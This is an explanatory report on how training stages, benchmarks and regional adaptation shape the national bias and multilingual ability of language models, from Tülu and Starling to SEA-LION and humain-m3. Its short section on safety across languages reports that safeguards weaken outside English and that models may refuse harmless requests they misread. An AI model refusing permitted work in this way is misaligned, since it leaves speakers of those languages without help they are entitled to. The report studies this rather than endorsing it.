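The language results depended on details of the training examples that the developers may not have intended. The makers of Tülu 2, a chat model based on Llama 2, meant to train it in English, but 13.1% of their examples were in other languages, mostly in conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Tülu improved at reading comprehension in all nine languages tested. The examples for Hugging Face's Zephyr were 99.9% English, and on a second test, which involved finding answers in a passage, Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine languages. Every chat model got worse at Bengali on that test. Tülu's data included 71 Bengali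 examples and Zephyr's had none.

Ryan and colleagues also compared the models' answers to 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. The answers of Llama 2's base model were closer to Nigerians' than to Americans' by 2.5 points, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match, while the chat model's were closer to Americans' by 3.5 points. Between the base and chat models, the lean towards Americans over Jordanians grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points, and over Chinese people from 1.4 to 3.1. The balance between Americans and Germans or Australians hardly changed. These shifts are modest, but they appeared in every model the researchers tested.

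Opinions *about* countries, by contrast, mostly did not carry over from the reward model to the chat model it trained. Ryan and colleagues collected 554 questions from the discussion site Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and put them to the reward model used to train a chat model called Starling. The reward model's ranking of countries closely matched the one Americans gave in a 2023 Gallup poll (correlation of 0.85). Starling's ranking, however, stayed close to that of its base model, Mistral 7B, and had little in common with the reward model's. The researchers suggest that questions like these hardly came up during preference training, so the reward model's opinions didn't affect Starling's answers.

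### Later studies of the training stages

In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) asked models open questions that don't name a place, such as what traditional dances exist, and told them to choose one. In English, base models spread their choices fairly evenly across countries. The chat models named more countries in total but concentrated heavily on the United States and Japan. A measure of evenness was lower for the chat model than for its base model in seven of the eight pairs, and very slightly higher in the other.

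The researchers could follow each training stage of the Olmo models, and most of the change came during supervised fine-tuning. Alibaba's Qwen models also shifted towards the United States and Japan. A Chinese developer's post-training can therefore make a model more likely to favour China in a dispute but less likely to mention China when asked about dances.

*Value Drifts* (2025) also found that supervised fine-tuning generally sets a model's values. The researchers trained versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 themselves, so they could vary the examples and the training method separately. Later preference training rarely changed the values much, but when the researchers built the preference data around particular values, the result depended on the algorithm.

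Two other studies found effects earlier in training. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, classified political texts in the training data of open models and found that the texts lean left overall. The stances in the data correlated strongly with the models' own stances. This correlation was already present in most base models and persisted through post-training. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) measured social stereotypes in successive versions of Olmo 2 and Pythia, another open model, and found that the models acquired these stereotypes mostly early in pretraining. The exact timing is uncertain because many of the early versions could not yet give valid answers.

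### Pretraining or post-training

These findings are compatible if national bias takes more than one form or has more than one source. The table lists what each study measured and where the researchers found the change.

| Outcome | Where it appeared | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable answers about China's government | Added pretraining text | Waight and colleagues |
| Siding with China in an incident | Post-training | Bladon and Bent |
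| Resemblance to Americans in opinion surveys | Post-training | Ryan and colleagues |
| Ranking of countries on Reddit questions | Pretraining | Ryan and colleagues |
| Choice of countries as cultural examples | Supervised fine-tuning | Fernandez de Landa and colleagues |
| Political stance | Already in most base models | Ceron and colleagues |

Waight and colleagues changed the pretraining text and kept the post-training the same. Bladon and Bent kept the pretraining text the same and compared models before and after post-training. Each comparison can show that the stage it varied matters, but can't rule out an effect of the other stage. Bladon and Bent's title, *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, therefore claims more than their experiment can support. Post-training also consists largely of data, much of which now comes from models. For example, GPT-4 rather than people supplied the preferences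 behind Starling's reward model.

The two causes also explain different observations. State-coordinated text in the shared web crawl could explain why American models give more favourable answers about China's government in Chinese, even though their developers have no reason to please it. It can't easily explain why DeepSeek R1 gave more favourable answers than GPT-4o to 99% of Waight and colleagues' questions about China, in English as well as Chinese. DeepSeek's own choices in selecting text or in post-training probably account for most of that difference. Neither cause explains why Chinese models resembled Americans on questions such as divorce in Haslett and colleagues' surveys. Part of the reason may be the shift towards American opinion that Ryan and colleagues found after post-training.

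A stronger test would vary both stages together. Researchers could train copies of one base model with and without state-coordinated text, give each copy two developers' styles of post-training, and ask all four models the same questions. If the text mattered under only one style, there would be no general answer to which stage causes the bias. The weaker effect after training on Chinese examples hints at this, but those examples were translations of everyday English instructions. Nobody has yet run the experiment with post-training that deals directly with Chinese politics, as a Chinese developer's presumably does.

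## Tests of ability across languages and local knowledge

Ability and local knowledge are easier to score than viewpoints because the questions have right answers. Researchers count a model's correct answers on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that everyone scores the same way. The score still depends on who wrote the questions and which country they had in mind.

### Translated English questions

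The cheapest way to build a multilingual benchmark is to translate an English one. The usual choice is MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to professional law. Translation gives every language the same questions, so a lower score in Yoruba than in English can't come from harder subject matter. But the questions still reflect an American education. A high score in Yoruba shows that the model can answer questions about American law in Yoruba, but it gives a law student in Lagos little evidence of how well the model answers questions about Nigerian law.

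Global-MMLU extends MMLU to 42 languages. Annotators labeled a sample of the original MMLU questions and found that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions that required geographic knowledge, 84.9% were about North America or Europe, so a model can raise its score on the Swahili version by learning more about the United States.

The researchers then ranked 14 models separately on the culturally sensitive questions and on the rest. The order differed from the ranking on the mixed sample about twice as much for the culturally sensitive questions as for the others. Chance may explain some of this, because there were fewer culturally sensitive questions. Models also scored differently on human and machine translations of the same questions. A clumsy translation can make a question unanswerable, so a low score may reflect the quality of the translation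 more than the model's ability.

### Local examinations and local writers

INCLUDE, another multiple-choice test, avoids translation by collecting questions from existing exams, such as school tests and professional licensing exams. Local examiners wrote them for local candidates, so a question about traffic law is about that country's law. The models in the original study often struggled with questions that needed regional knowledge, and did especially badly in languages that their developers had not deliberately trained them on. Newer models do much better. Claude Fable 5 scored 90.5%, according to a forum reader's notes on its *System Card*.

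Exam papers over-represent the languages that schools teach in. Many African secondary schools teach in English, French or Portuguese, so a language with tens of millions of speakers may have few papers to collect. History answers are also marked against what the examiners accept, which may be the government's account.

BLEnD tests models' knowledge of everyday life, such as food and holidays. It asked native speakers in 16 countries and regions the same questions, and counted a model's short answer as correct if it matched one that local people had given. This method can capture habits that exams don't cover, although only a few respondents represent a whole country.

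OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a more elaborate test, with 2,278 questions about Indian culture and daily life. Its 261 experts include a scholar of Kannada linguistics, a chess grandmaster and an award-winning Malayalam poet. They wrote the questions directly in Indian languages, including Hinglish, the everyday mixture of Hindi and English. For each question, they also wrote an ideal answer and a list of criteria, with more points for the more important ones. A model checks which criteria an answer meets:

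score = points for the criteria met ÷ total points available

Suppose a question about the design of a temple awards 5 points for explaining the layout, 3 for the religious purpose and 2 for the right period. An answer that misses only the religious purpose scores 70%. A model can't do well on such questions by guessing. But the score depends on whether the grading model understands Odia or Punjabi well enough to apply the criteria.

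OpenAI kept only the questions about India that most of its strongest models failed to answer acceptably. GPT-5 scored below 40% on them, according to the news site Parameter. Because OpenAI had removed the easier questions, this score doesn't mean that GPT-5 would fail most questions about India.

The filtering also puts the models used for it at a disadvantage. Two equally good models might each answer 60 of 100 draft questions correctly, with unrelated mistakes. If the test's makers keep only the 40 questions the first model missed, that model scores zero, while the second still scores about 60%. OpenAI filtered with several models, which weakens the effect on each of them, but acknowledges that the test may be unfair to its own products. It also warns against ranking languages by their scores, since each language has different questions.

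| Test | Who supplied the questions | Languages | How answers are graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global-MMLU | Writers of English test questions, then translators | 42 | Match with the correct option |
| INCLUDE | Local examiners | 44 | Match with the correct option |
| BLEnD | Researchers, with answers from native speakers | 13 | Match with local people's answers |
| IndQA | Indian experts | 12 | Experts' criteria, which a model applies |

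### What an average can hide

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 acknowledges that the quality of the model's output varies by language. But it reports multilingual results as averages: 94.0% on Global-MMLU and 93.0% on MILU, which tests culturally grounded knowledge in ten Indian languages and English.

An average of 94.0% over 42 languages is compatible with a very poor result in one of them. If 41 languages scored 95%, the last could score as little as 53%:

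(41 × 95 + 53) ÷ 42 = 94.0

Languages outside the test don't affect the average. The world has more than 7,000 languages, according to Massey University's *AI speaks English*, so Global-MMLU leaves out over 99% of them. A multilingual score based on 14 widely spoken languages leaves out even more.

The *Multilingual support* page in Anthropic's developer documentation gives separate Global-MMLU results for 14 languages besides English, each as a percentage of the same model's English score. The table below compares some of them with results from an earlier version of the page, which covered models released in 2025.

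| Language | Fable 5.2 (2026) | Haiku 5.5 (2026) | Opus 4.1 (2025) | Haiku 4.5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 99.5% | 97.4% | 96.9% | 93.5% |
| Korean | 99.6% | 97.0% | 96.6% | 93.3% |
| Hindi | 99.4% | 96.6% | 96.8% | 92.4% |
| Bengali | 99.2% | 95.4% | 95.7% | 90.4% |
| Swahili | 99.2% | 94.0% | 89.8% | 78.3% |
| Yoruba | 98.5% | 87.0% | 80.3% | 52.7% |

The gap between English and other languages has narrowed most in the languages where it was widest. Fable 5.2 does almost as well in Yoruba as in English, and even Haiku 5.5, the smallest current Claude model, does better in Yoruba than the much larger Opus 4.1 did. The comparison between years is rough because the earlier results came from a version of MMLU that professional translators made for OpenAI, and the translations may differ. The 2026 models also ran at their highest reasoning setting, which many users won't pay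 for.

One weak language changes an average only slightly. Haiku 5.5's mean over all 14 languages is 96.3% of its English score, and leaving out Yoruba would raise it only to 97.0%.

Percentages of the English score also make a weak result look better than it is, because a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. If a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest, then:

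score = k + (1 – k) ÷ 4

If Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 scored 83% in English, its Yoruba score would be 52.7% of that, or about 44%. By this formula, it would have known 77% of the answers in English but only 25% in Yoruba, about a third as many, although its score would be about half as high. Haiku 5.5 is far better, but if it gets 90% right in English, it still makes more than twice as many mistakes in Yoruba as in English.

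### Comparing developers

Anthropic's 2025 figures use OpenAI's translated version of MMLU. OpenAI has published its own models' results on it for each language, including Swahili and Yoruba, so both companies have tested their models on the same questions in the same languages. Anthropic's 2026 figures use Global-MMLU instead.

OpenAI has also tested African languages that its translated MMLU leaves out. For GPT-4o's 2024 system card, it worked with outside researchers to create tests in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba. One test used translated school science questions from ARC-Easy, an English benchmark. GPT-4 scored 89.7% in English and 83.5% in Swahili, but only 27–32% in the other four languages, which is hardly better than guessing. OpenAI reported that the newer GPT-4o scored 66–75% in those four.

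Google's published results for Gemini 3 Pro, which Kellogg (2025) transcribed in *Bluesky Thread*, compare models from three developers on the same tests but give only averages. On a multilingual version of MMLU, Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.8%, GPT-5.1 91.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 89.1%. On Global PIQA, a test of everyday common sense in more than 100 languages, Gemini scored 93.4% and Claude 90.1%. These averages are so close that the leading developer could easily be behind in any one language. All three companies have since released newer models, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon from October 2026.

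Anthropic's table omits 27 of the languages in Global-MMLU, including Igbo and Chichewa, although the average in the system card includes them. Most of the world's languages have no version of any of these tests, so developers cannot report results for them. *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (2025) is a public leaderboard that covers up to 200 languages and combines tests of translation, question answering, mathematics and reasoning. Regional leaderboards, such as SEA-HELM for South-East Asia, cover fewer languages.

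### Web text as a substitute for test scores

Where nobody has tested models in a language, the amount of text in it can be a rough guide to how well they handle it. In August 2026, the economist Daniel Mahler used this measure instead of testing models in the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* He plotted the number of speakers of each language against the number of web addresses in it. As in Common Crawl's figures, languages spoken mainly in poorer countries have few pages for their number of speakers. Mahler concludes that models often lack the accuracy and nuance to be useful where information is hardest to get.

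Burkert and colleagues found a strong correlation between the amount of web text in a language and translation quality, which supports the general argument. But the correlation is less reliable for predicting how well a particular model handles a particular language. Yoruba, for example, has little text online, yet Fable 5.2 answers multiple-choice questions in it almost as well as in English.

Usage figures can't replace tests either. Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026), in *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, report that ChatGPT received nearly 50 times as many visits per internet user in high-income countries as in low-income ones in May 2025. They attribute the gap to several causes besides language, including the cost of mobile data and shortages of digital skills and computing power. In low-income countries, a five-gigabyte data package costs more than 15% of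 an average person's total budget. Many people there would therefore rarely use a chatbot even if it wrote their language perfectly.

### Knowledge of particular countries

XNationQA tests whether a model's knowledge of a country depends on the language of the question. It covers 1,760 wars, leaders, national parks and World Heritage sites in nine countries (Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues, *Do You Know About My Nation?*, 2025). A model has to choose the year a war began, the year a leader was born, or the region where a park or site is located. Each item has four wordings in each of seven languages, making 49,280 questions.

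Models usually did best in English, and were often more accurate about a country in English than in that country's main language. GPT-4, the most accurate overall at 72%, placed 96% of the heritage sites correctly in English, 88% in Hindi and 81% in Chinese. But some models did better on India, China and Japan than on Germany or Spain.

Some of the scores don't measure knowledge alone. Mixtral, a model from Mistral, chose the right birth year for 89% of leaders in English but only 9% in Hindi. Guessing would have scored about 25%, so Mixtral probably failed to return a valid option for most of the Hindi questions, though it may have known many of the dates.

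The questions could also favour English. Tanwar and colleagues took their lists from English Wikipedia and translated them with Google Translate and GPT-4. Language experts gave a sample of the translations an average of 4.55 out of 5 for grammar, fluency and coherence. A translation could score well on all three and still use a different name for a park from the one Hindi speakers know.

The main results are out of date because they come from models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4. MILU and IndQA provide newer evidence for India. Both cover the same ten Indian languages and English, and IndQA adds Hinglish. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 93.0% on MILU's multiple-choice questions in 2026, while GPT-5 scored below 40% on IndQA's written answers in 2025. The difference can't be attributed to format alone, because the models are a year apart and OpenAI deliberately kept hard questions in IndQA. But it shows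 that a model could score near the maximum on one test of Indian knowledge and much lower on another.

### Safety in different languages

A model can be fluent in a language but less safe in it than in English. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests mainly during post-training, and if most of the examples are in English, the behaviour may carry over only partly to other languages. In these languages, a model may also refuse harmless requests that it misinterprets.

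*The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025) urges developers to report results for each language so that users can see where a model is weak. It also calls for checks on which languages safety research covers, and for more funding and computing power for researchers who work in neglected languages.

Government AI institutes have started to work together to test safeguards across languages. In a 2025 exercise led by Singapore's institute, participants from countries including Japan, Kenya, France and the United Kingdom tested two open-weight models in ten languages, among them Swahili, Farsi and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on subjects such as privacy and crime, and both people and an AI model judged the replies. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm.

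The AI judge also varied in reliability, which is a problem for any developer that uses one to check replies in languages its staff can't read. If the judge misinterprets a reply in Telugu, it may pass an unsafe answer or fail a safe one. Translated prompts have the same limitation as translated examinations, because laws and social dangers differ between countries.

### Whether the gap is closing

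The scores support the view that stronger general models are closing the gap, even without special versions for each language. GPT-4 scored barely above chance in Yoruba, GPT-4o got about two-thirds of the science questions right, and Fable 5.2 nearly matches its own English score on a harder test. Burkert and colleagues also found that low-resource languages catch up further with each new generation of models. Developers have a commercial reason to continue. Burkert suggests in TechRadar's *'A transformative moment'* that they are turning to multilingual data partly because they have probably used up the best English text.

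Most of this progress, however, is on tests where the model recognises the right answer instead of writing one. A model could choose the correct option in Yoruba every time and still write a stiff or ungrammatical letter. OpenAI built IndQA partly because the leading models now score so close together on translated MMLU that the test hardly distinguishes them. TechRadar cautions that a high mark on a synthetic benchmark, such as 4.5 out of 5, does not guarantee fluency in real use.

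Surangika Ranathunga, a computer scientist from Sri Lanka, told Massey University, where she works, about a word problem that a model had written for schoolchildren. In it, someone travels from Britain to Sri Lanka with Ceylon tea as a gift, which makes no sense because Ceylon tea comes from Sri Lanka. A teacher would notice the mistake, but the arithmetic may be correct, so a mathematics test scored by a program that checks only the final number would miss it.

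People in poorer countries may also not use the strongest models. Mahler and colleagues recommend "Small AI" for these countries, meaning light applications that run on ordinary phones with a weak or intermittent connection. In Anthropic's results, the smallest model has by far the largest gap between English and Yoruba, and a model small enough to run on a phone would probably have a larger one. Larger models are also harder to afford in many low-resource languages because text in those languages takes more tokens. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) argues that developing countries don't need to build giant general-purpose models but must adapt the AI tools they import to local languages and institutions.

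## Regional models and the models they are built on

Many governments are already paying for AI in their own languages. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counted 184 government-backed "sovereign AI" projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *MiniMax M3“入籍”沙特，中国开源模型拿下“国家级大客户”*. These projects aim to give a country AI that it controls. The number of projects that further train an existing open-weight model has more than doubled since the end of 2024.

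Regional models of this kind are natural experiments on how much a developer matters, because the starting model's earlier training stays the same. But the new developer usually changes the training text, the example answers and the judging model together, so it is hard to separate their effects.

### Three routes to a regional model

A regional developer can train a model from scratch, continue the pretraining of an existing one, or limit its work to post-training.

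| Route | What the regional developer chooses | What it inherits | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | Tokenizer, training text and post-training | Whatever is in shared web text and in example answers from other models | Apertus, Prelude 9B |
| Continued pretraining | Added text, and usually post-training | Earlier pretraining and usually the tokenizer | SEA-LION v4.8, humain-m3 |
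| Post-training only | Example answers and judges | All the pretraining text and the tokenizer | SEA-LION v4.5 |

Developers usually keep the tokenizer because the rest of the model depends on it. A model holds a learned list of numbers for each entry in its vocabulary, and a new entry for a Khmer word would start without useful numbers. But keeping the tokenizer limits what added text can achieve. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), a report on the newest of Singapore's regional models, found that the tokenizer the model inherited from Nvidia cuts Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer did. A billion tokens of Tamil therefore contain only about a fifth as much writing as they would with the earlier tokenizer.

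Continued pretraining can also erode a model's existing skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Developers counter it by mixing in the kinds of text the model has already been trained on. In *SEA-LION*, Ng, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report that they chose the mixture for version 3 by running small trials of 10 billion tokens each. They settled on 55% South-East Asian languages, 25% English and 20% code.

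Another remedy is merging, which combines the parameters of several related models into one. In the last step of building one version 3 model, its developers merged the adapted versions back into Meta's original Llama. Merging can restore lost skills, but it may also restore some of the original model's outlook.

### SEA-LION's starting models

AI Singapore, a national programme based at the National University of Singapore, has developed SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network) since 2023. In *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*, Thian describes it as a layer of regional knowledge on top of global open models, and lists versions built on Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Apertus. AI Singapore has since built a version on Nvidia's Nemotron as well.

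Developers have mostly made these choices for practical reasons. Ng and colleagues chose Google's Gemma 2 because it had the best multilingual scores among models of its size. They added Llama 3.1, which was weaker, to show that their method worked on other models too.

AI Singapore turned to Alibaba's Qwen 3 as the base for version 4 of its Sea-Lion model. Computer Weekly's *AI Singapore taps Alibaba Cloud to power Sea-Lion model* quotes an Alibaba manager on Qwen's multilingual and reasoning strengths, and reports that the new model can run on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. The article calls the added training on more than 100 billion South-East Asian tokens "post-training", but *OpenSeal* (2026), a paper on a rival regional model, calls it continued pretraining. The second label fits better, because post-training rarely involves so much text. Alibaba had already trained Qwen 3 on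 36 trillion tokens, and 100 billion is less than 0.3% of that.

| Version | Starting model | Added pretraining text |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B | 200 billion tokens |
| 4 | Qwen 3 32B | About 100 billion tokens in 7 languages |
| 4 | Gemma 3 | About 500 billion tokens in 11 languages |
| 4.5 | Qwen 3.6 27B | None |
| 4.8 | Nemotron 3 30B | 150 billion tokens |
| 4.8 | Nemotron 3 120B | 33.5 billion tokens |

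AI Singapore skipped continued pretraining for version 4.5, from May 2026. According to the model card, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, the team used distillation, which trains a smaller model to reproduce the probabilities that a larger one gives to each possible next token, and then merged models. The larger model was another Qwen, with 397 billion parameters. AI Singapore chose the regional material, but Alibaba's model set the standard for a good answer. The card also warns that AI Singapore has not trained the model for safety and leaves that to its users.

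For version 4.8, AI Singapore returned to continued pretraining but kept a similar arrangement for post-training. The new model wrote answers, and Nvidia's largest Nemotron model showed which tokens it would have been more likely to produce at each point. AI Singapore then merged the result with Nvidia's own chat models.

### What adaptation adds

AI Singapore measures its progress with SEA-HELM, a set of tests it designs itself. The current version covers seven languages. Native speakers help plan and build the tests, which cover grammar, local knowledge, safety and following instructions. In one test, the model reads about an everyday situation in the Philippines and must give a culturally appropriate response. The researchers rescale the scores so that random guessing earns about zero, and they weight each language equally in the average.

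| Language | Nemotron 3 30B | SEA-LION v4.8 30B | Nemotron 3 120B | SEA-LION v4.8 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 3.2 | 10.6 | 5.0 | 31.4 |
| Tamil | 22.5 | 33.1 | 21.8 | 56.4 |
| Thai | 62.9 | 62.6 | 56.6 | 68.7 |
| Vietnamese | 60.7 | 64.9 | 55.3 | 70.4 |
| Filipino | 55.5 | 61.8 | 66.9 | 71.0 |
| Malay | 58.0 | 62.1 | 68.7 | 73.3 |
| Indonesian | 65.4 | 65.9 | 70.8 | 73.1 |
| Average | 46.9 | 51.6 | 49.3 | 63.4 |

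Burmese and Tamil account for about three-fifths of the larger model's average gain. Indonesian, which Nemotron already handled fairly well, improved by only 2.3 points. The larger model gained three times as many points as the smaller one with less than a quarter as much added text, so the amount of text doesn't explain the difference in their gains.

Local knowledge improved less reliably than the averages suggest. On the cultural tests, the larger model's scores rose in all seven languages, but the smaller model's fell from 50.7 to 49.0 in Thai and from 10.2 to 3.3 in Tamil.

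The gains for version 3 were probably smaller than reported. Ng and colleagues report that adaptation raised Llama's average on SEA-HELM from 41.48 to 61.84, and Gemma's from 55.33 to 69.35. But these averages don't seem to follow from the ten scores published with them. A plain average of those scores rises from 54.7 to 66.4 for Llama, and only from 68.2 to 71.8 for Gemma. Unmodified Gemma also beat the adapted Llama on seven of the ten. For a team with a small budget, choosing a better starting model could therefore achieve as much as months of regional training.

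### Humain's Arabic model

A new developer doesn't always take over when a model goes through continued pretraining. On 3 September 2026, the Saudi state-backed company Humain announced humain-m3, an Arabic model built on MiniMax-M3 from the Chinese company MiniMax. Chinese coverage presented it as a Saudi adaptation. *大模型出海有新模式！沙特基于MiniMax底座，打造本土阿拉伯语大模型* (王, 2026) describes MiniMax as supplying the open model and a Saudi team as adapting it. An analyst quoted in *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model* (Liu, 2026) expected the Saudi side to gain infrastructure it could control and upgrade.

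Humain's own account gives MiniMax a larger role. The headline of its release describes the model as "Developed by MiniMax" (HUMAIN, 2026), and the announcement, as carried by GDN Online, says that Humain commissioned the model and MiniMax delivered it. If so, MiniMax built the starting model and also carried out the regional training, so humain-m3 differs from the starting model more in who owns it than in who developed it.

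The model has 428 billion parameters and was further pretrained on more than a trillion tokens of text originally written in Arabic. The announcement came only three months after the release of MiniMax-M3.

In Humain's tests, humain-m3 averaged 89.37% on seven public Arabic benchmarks. 华尔街见闻 reports that this is 9.03 points above the unmodified MiniMax-M3, so adaptation removed almost half of the errors. The lead over general models is much smaller, with Claude Opus 5 scoring 87.34% and GPT-5.6 Sol 87.30%.

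According to 王, the benchmarks cover comprehension, local knowledge, academic questions, fluency and truthfulness, among other things. They test ability and knowledge, not values. HUMAIN (2025) had advertised an earlier model, ALLAM 34B, as "Fluent in Islamic Culture, Values and Heritage". Humain published humain-m3's scores before finishing the model's safety training and alignment, so the version it planned to release for download in October may answer sensitive questions differently.

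### Training from scratch

A developer that trains a model from scratch can choose its tokenizer and training text, but this takes far more computing than continued pretraining of an existing model. Training Apertus 1.0 and Prelude 9B took roughly 70 to 100 times as many tokens as continued pretraining of the smaller SEA-LION v4.8 model. AI Singapore completed that continued pretraining in under five days on 32 Nvidia H200 chips.

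Training a model from scratch also gives less independence than it seems to, because Prelude's training text was mostly English and technical, and Apertus was trained partly on answers from other companies' models.

The clearer advantage of Apertus is its openness. The Apertus team published its training data and methods, so a group that builds on Apertus, as AI Singapore has, can find out what text the base model was trained on. This is not possible with Qwen.

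### Whether local development brings local values

Regional developers often promise a model that understands local culture as well as the language. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) tested this promise in India. It compared six Indian models of 7 to 24 billion parameters with six general ones, including GPT-4o and models from Meta, Google and Mistral. Several of the Indian models were built on one of the general models in the study.

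The researchers first placed the models on the Inglehart–Welzel map of cultural values. With ordinary English prompts, every Indian model was farther from India than the United States is, so an average American's answers would represent Indian values better. Sarvam-M was the closest of the Indian models, but the Mistral model that the company Sarvam built it from was closer still.

They then used 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans differ. For each question, they measured how similar the model's distribution of answers was to each country's, and scaled the difference:

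lean = (similarity to India – similarity to the US) ÷ (1 – similarity between India and the US)

Suppose a model's similarity is 0.5 to India and 0.6 to the United States, and the two countries' similarity to each other is 0.5. The model's lean is then –0.1 ÷ 0.5 = –0.2, a fifth of the largest possible lean towards the United States. A score of +1 would mean full agreement with India.

No model leaned significantly towards India. Sarvam-M scored about –0.22, leaning further towards the United States than the Mistral model it was built on. Two other Indian models, Krutrim-2 and Nanda, also leaned towards the United States, while the remaining three scored close to zero. Agarwal and colleagues count neutrality as a failure for a model made for India. A score near zero could also mean that a model's answers showed no consistent opinion, since a model that answers almost at random is about equally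 far from both countries. Two of the three also did little better than chance on a separate test of etiquette.

One question was whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. In India, 53% of respondents called it somewhat or very good, while Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98%. Indian users may not want a model to match public opinion more closely here. A model could instead describe the range of Indian views, or take whichever view the user asks for. It would have to endorse military rule about half the time only if it were designed to repeat each opinion as often as the public holds it.

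The tests of cultural knowledge do not have this problem because their questions have accepted answers. The table shows how often models correctly answered questions about customs before and after adaptation.

| Starting model | Indian model | Questions about India | Questions about the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Gajendra | 57% → 45% | 69% → 59% |
| Llama 2 7B | Airavata | 57% → 52% | 69% → 70% |
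| Gemma 7B | Aryabhatta | 50% → 53% | 82% → 74% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | Sarvam-M | 81% → 79% | 92% → 87% |

Only 46 questions were about India, so a change of two or three points is about one question. Gajendra's loss is harder to dismiss, and so is Sarvam-M's on the etiquette test, where its accuracy on Indian situations fell from 61% to 35%. In one example, Sarvam-M treated passing the salt with the left hand as acceptable, which the Mistral model did not. Many Indians consider it disrespectful.

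Some of these losses may reflect differences in post-training. Agarwal and colleagues used the companies' finished chat models as the "before" versions, even when the Indian developers had started from base models. An Indian team with less money for post-training could produce a model that is less accurate than Meta's chat model without having removed any knowledge from Llama.

The researchers also had 115 Indians write short texts, some with autocomplete suggestions from Sarvam-M or GPT-4o. For essays about food and public figures, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian. When one participant wrote about India's Independence Day, Sarvam-M suggested a barbecue, as if for the American holiday. Telling the model that it was helping an Indian user made all its first suggestions Indian, but the descriptions remained generic, with phrases such as "spices that tell a story".

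Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the cause was the Indian developers' own text. Three of the teams had machine-translated English example answers into Indian languages, so their models learned to express the same content in Hindi. Original Indian text was scarce, and one collection had only about 6,000 Hindi how-to articles. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it by varying the training text. The explanation also has little bearing on a model such as humain-m3, whose developer added a trillion tokens of original text.

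Shahid compared GPT-4 with a small Abu Dhabi model and found no benefit from regional development. Shahid explains this by proposing that, in general, a developer's location affects how a model represents a region only if the training text is largely separate from Western online writing. That would fit the Indian results and some of the findings on Chinese models. It fits less well with Buyl and colleagues' finding that two Gulf models judged political figures very differently from Western models, although the Gulf models answered only in Arabic and English.

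### Which local people a model should match

"Local values" is also an imprecise target, because people in the same country disagree. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, collected the Re3Culture dataset from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. On their measure of values, differences between groups within a country, such as age groups, averaged 0.306, almost as much as the 0.354 between countries.

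They compared these people's answers with those of general models, regional models and models fine-tuned on cultural data. All three kinds of model came closer to the human answers when asked to play a member of the culture, but a random sample of real participants was still much closer. That is a demanding standard, because the sample was drawn from the reference group itself. The models' answers also varied less than the people's, and generally matched those of adults under 45 better than those of older adults. In Singapore, they matched the answers of the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities better than those of smaller groups such as Eurasians.

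Yao and colleagues found that a person's answers to a standard values questionnaire predicted which of two values they would put first in a specific situation only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A regional developer that trains a model to match a national survey may therefore do little to improve its advice about a family quarrel.

Local ratings have a similar weakness. The researchers read the reasons users gave for preferring one answer in conversations about values and controversies from PRISM, a public collection of ratings. Only 11.4% mentioned values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. A developer that asks Indonesians only which answer they prefer would mostly learn which one was more useful.

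### Political views after adaptation

A regional model could also inherit political refusals or official framing from its starting model. Ozerov's tests of adapted Qwen models suggest that these tendencies often weaken but can reappear. The outcome probably depends on whether the new training covers the same subjects. For example, training on a million Thai conversations about recipes and homework would be unlikely to change a model's answers about Taiwan much.

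The method of adaptation also affects what a regional model inherits from the model it is built on. When AI Singapore distilled a larger Qwen model into SEA-LION v4.5, it rewarded agreement with Qwen on every prompt, including any that touched on politics. The SEA-HELM benchmark would not detect an inherited political lean, because its eight categories include culture and safety but not political viewpoint. A direct test would put the same questions about China to Qwen 3.6 27B and SEA-LION v4.5, in English and in the region's languages.

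This matters more as Chinese models become the usual starting point. In the year to spring 2026, they accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face and overtook American models for the first time, according to 王's summary of the platform's report. Downloads are an imperfect measure of influence, since one automated system can download the same model thousands of times. But the figures are consistent with the earlier evidence that developers now build mostly on Chinese models.

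### Whether governments should pay for regional models

Supporters of regional models argue that companies will neglect languages with few paying customers. Some widely used open models do perform poorly in such languages. Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter model did little better than chance overall in Burmese until AI Singapore adapted it. General models may also struggle with local sources. 华尔街见闻 cites a Korean test in which leading models had to search Korean websites and got 30% to 46% of the answers right. Without a matching English test, this doesn't show that the language was the problem.

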